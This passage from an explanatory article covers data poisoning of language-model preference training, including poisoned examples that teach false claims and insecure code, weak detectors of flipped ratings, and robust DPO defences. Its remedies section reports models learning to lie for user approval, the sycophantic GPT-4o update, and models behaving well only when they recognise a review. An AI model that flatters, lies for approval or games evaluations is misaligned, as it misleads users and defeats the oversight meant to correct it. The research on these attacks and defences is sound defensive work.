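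The attack was weaker when the model had to write its own answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, it fell back on what it had learned earlier about the invented animal and the financial news. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers contained the false content. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach and appeared in 60% of its solutions after only 200 poisoned examples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a different training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Hillel and colleagues did not attack a commercial system, and companies may have filters that these experiments lacked.

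False ratings are hard to filter out because each one can look like an ordinary opinion. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors on poisoned preference pairs for image generators. Detectors based on reward scores found at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs when set to flag 5% of the clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 pairs were poisoned, such a detector would find at most about nine of them and wrongly flag about 495 clean ones.

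A defence can instead limit the damage without finding the false ratings. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who swaps the better and worse answers in up to $K$ pairs. They describe each answer by a list of numbers, $\psi$, and give each pair a score:

$$s = \beta\,\lVert \psi(\text{better}) - \psi(\text{worse}) \rVert$$

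Here $\beta$ is a setting of the training method. The score measures how strongly a swap would affect training. Swapping the answers only changes the sign of the difference, so the score is the same whether or not somebody has swapped them. The defence removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, or gives them less weight.

The researchers swapped 30% of 160,000 pairs, which they call a severe test. When the attacker swapped the highest-scoring pairs, removing them cut the distance from a model trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker chose pairs to steer the model towards a particular goal, the distance was only 9% smaller with removal than with a standard method that keeps the model close to its starting point. The defence also discards honest data, so it can do more harm than good when the attack is small. The guarantees apply to a simple type of model and require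 the defender to know an upper limit on the number of swaps.

An attacker can also watch how a system changes and adjust the next ratings in response. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees against this kind of attack and tests them on a simple reward model for the helpfulness of answers, but these results are still far from a guarantee for a full chatbot.

### Which remedies help

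**Independent judgements** can reveal when users' approval does not match good behaviour, as OpenAI's expert testers partly did. These judgements have to cover the people at risk. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them, so reviewers should deliberately look for such users. The judgements also have to be kept out of training. When Williams and colleagues used a judge to filter the training data, the model learned behaviour that the judge missed. A model whose goal is to please graders may also behave well only because it recognises the review as a test.

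**Limiting each user's influence** makes it harder to attack the system with false ratings. If an attack needs 100 ratings and the system counts at most five per account, the attacker needs 20 accounts instead of one. That would stop a lone prankster but not somebody who can create accounts automatically. The limit also wouldn't protect the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' simulations, because those users rate honestly and may each give only a few ratings. Yang and colleagues' defence limits the influence of each comparison, not each user, so one user can still contribute many weaker ones.

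Freezing the decoder between checks prevents errors from building up unnoticed and gives testers a stable version to compare with the next one. How long it can stay frozen depends on the signal, and for implanted electrodes two weeks can be too long. A system could therefore ask the user to aim at a few known targets each day and accept an update only if it improves the results. A learner can still influence people while the decoder is frozen. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a thumbs-up counted as approval throughout, and the model learned to get it by lying.

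**Rewarding considered approval** tackles that problem more directly. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Suppose 90% of users approve when a chatbot tells them that their flight is booked, but only 5% still approve after they find out that it isn't. Using only the second rating removes the reward for lying. However, later ratings are rarer, and people may not remember which answer they are judging. Waiting also works better against lies than against persuasion, because someone whom a chatbot has talked into a bad habit may still be grateful a month later.
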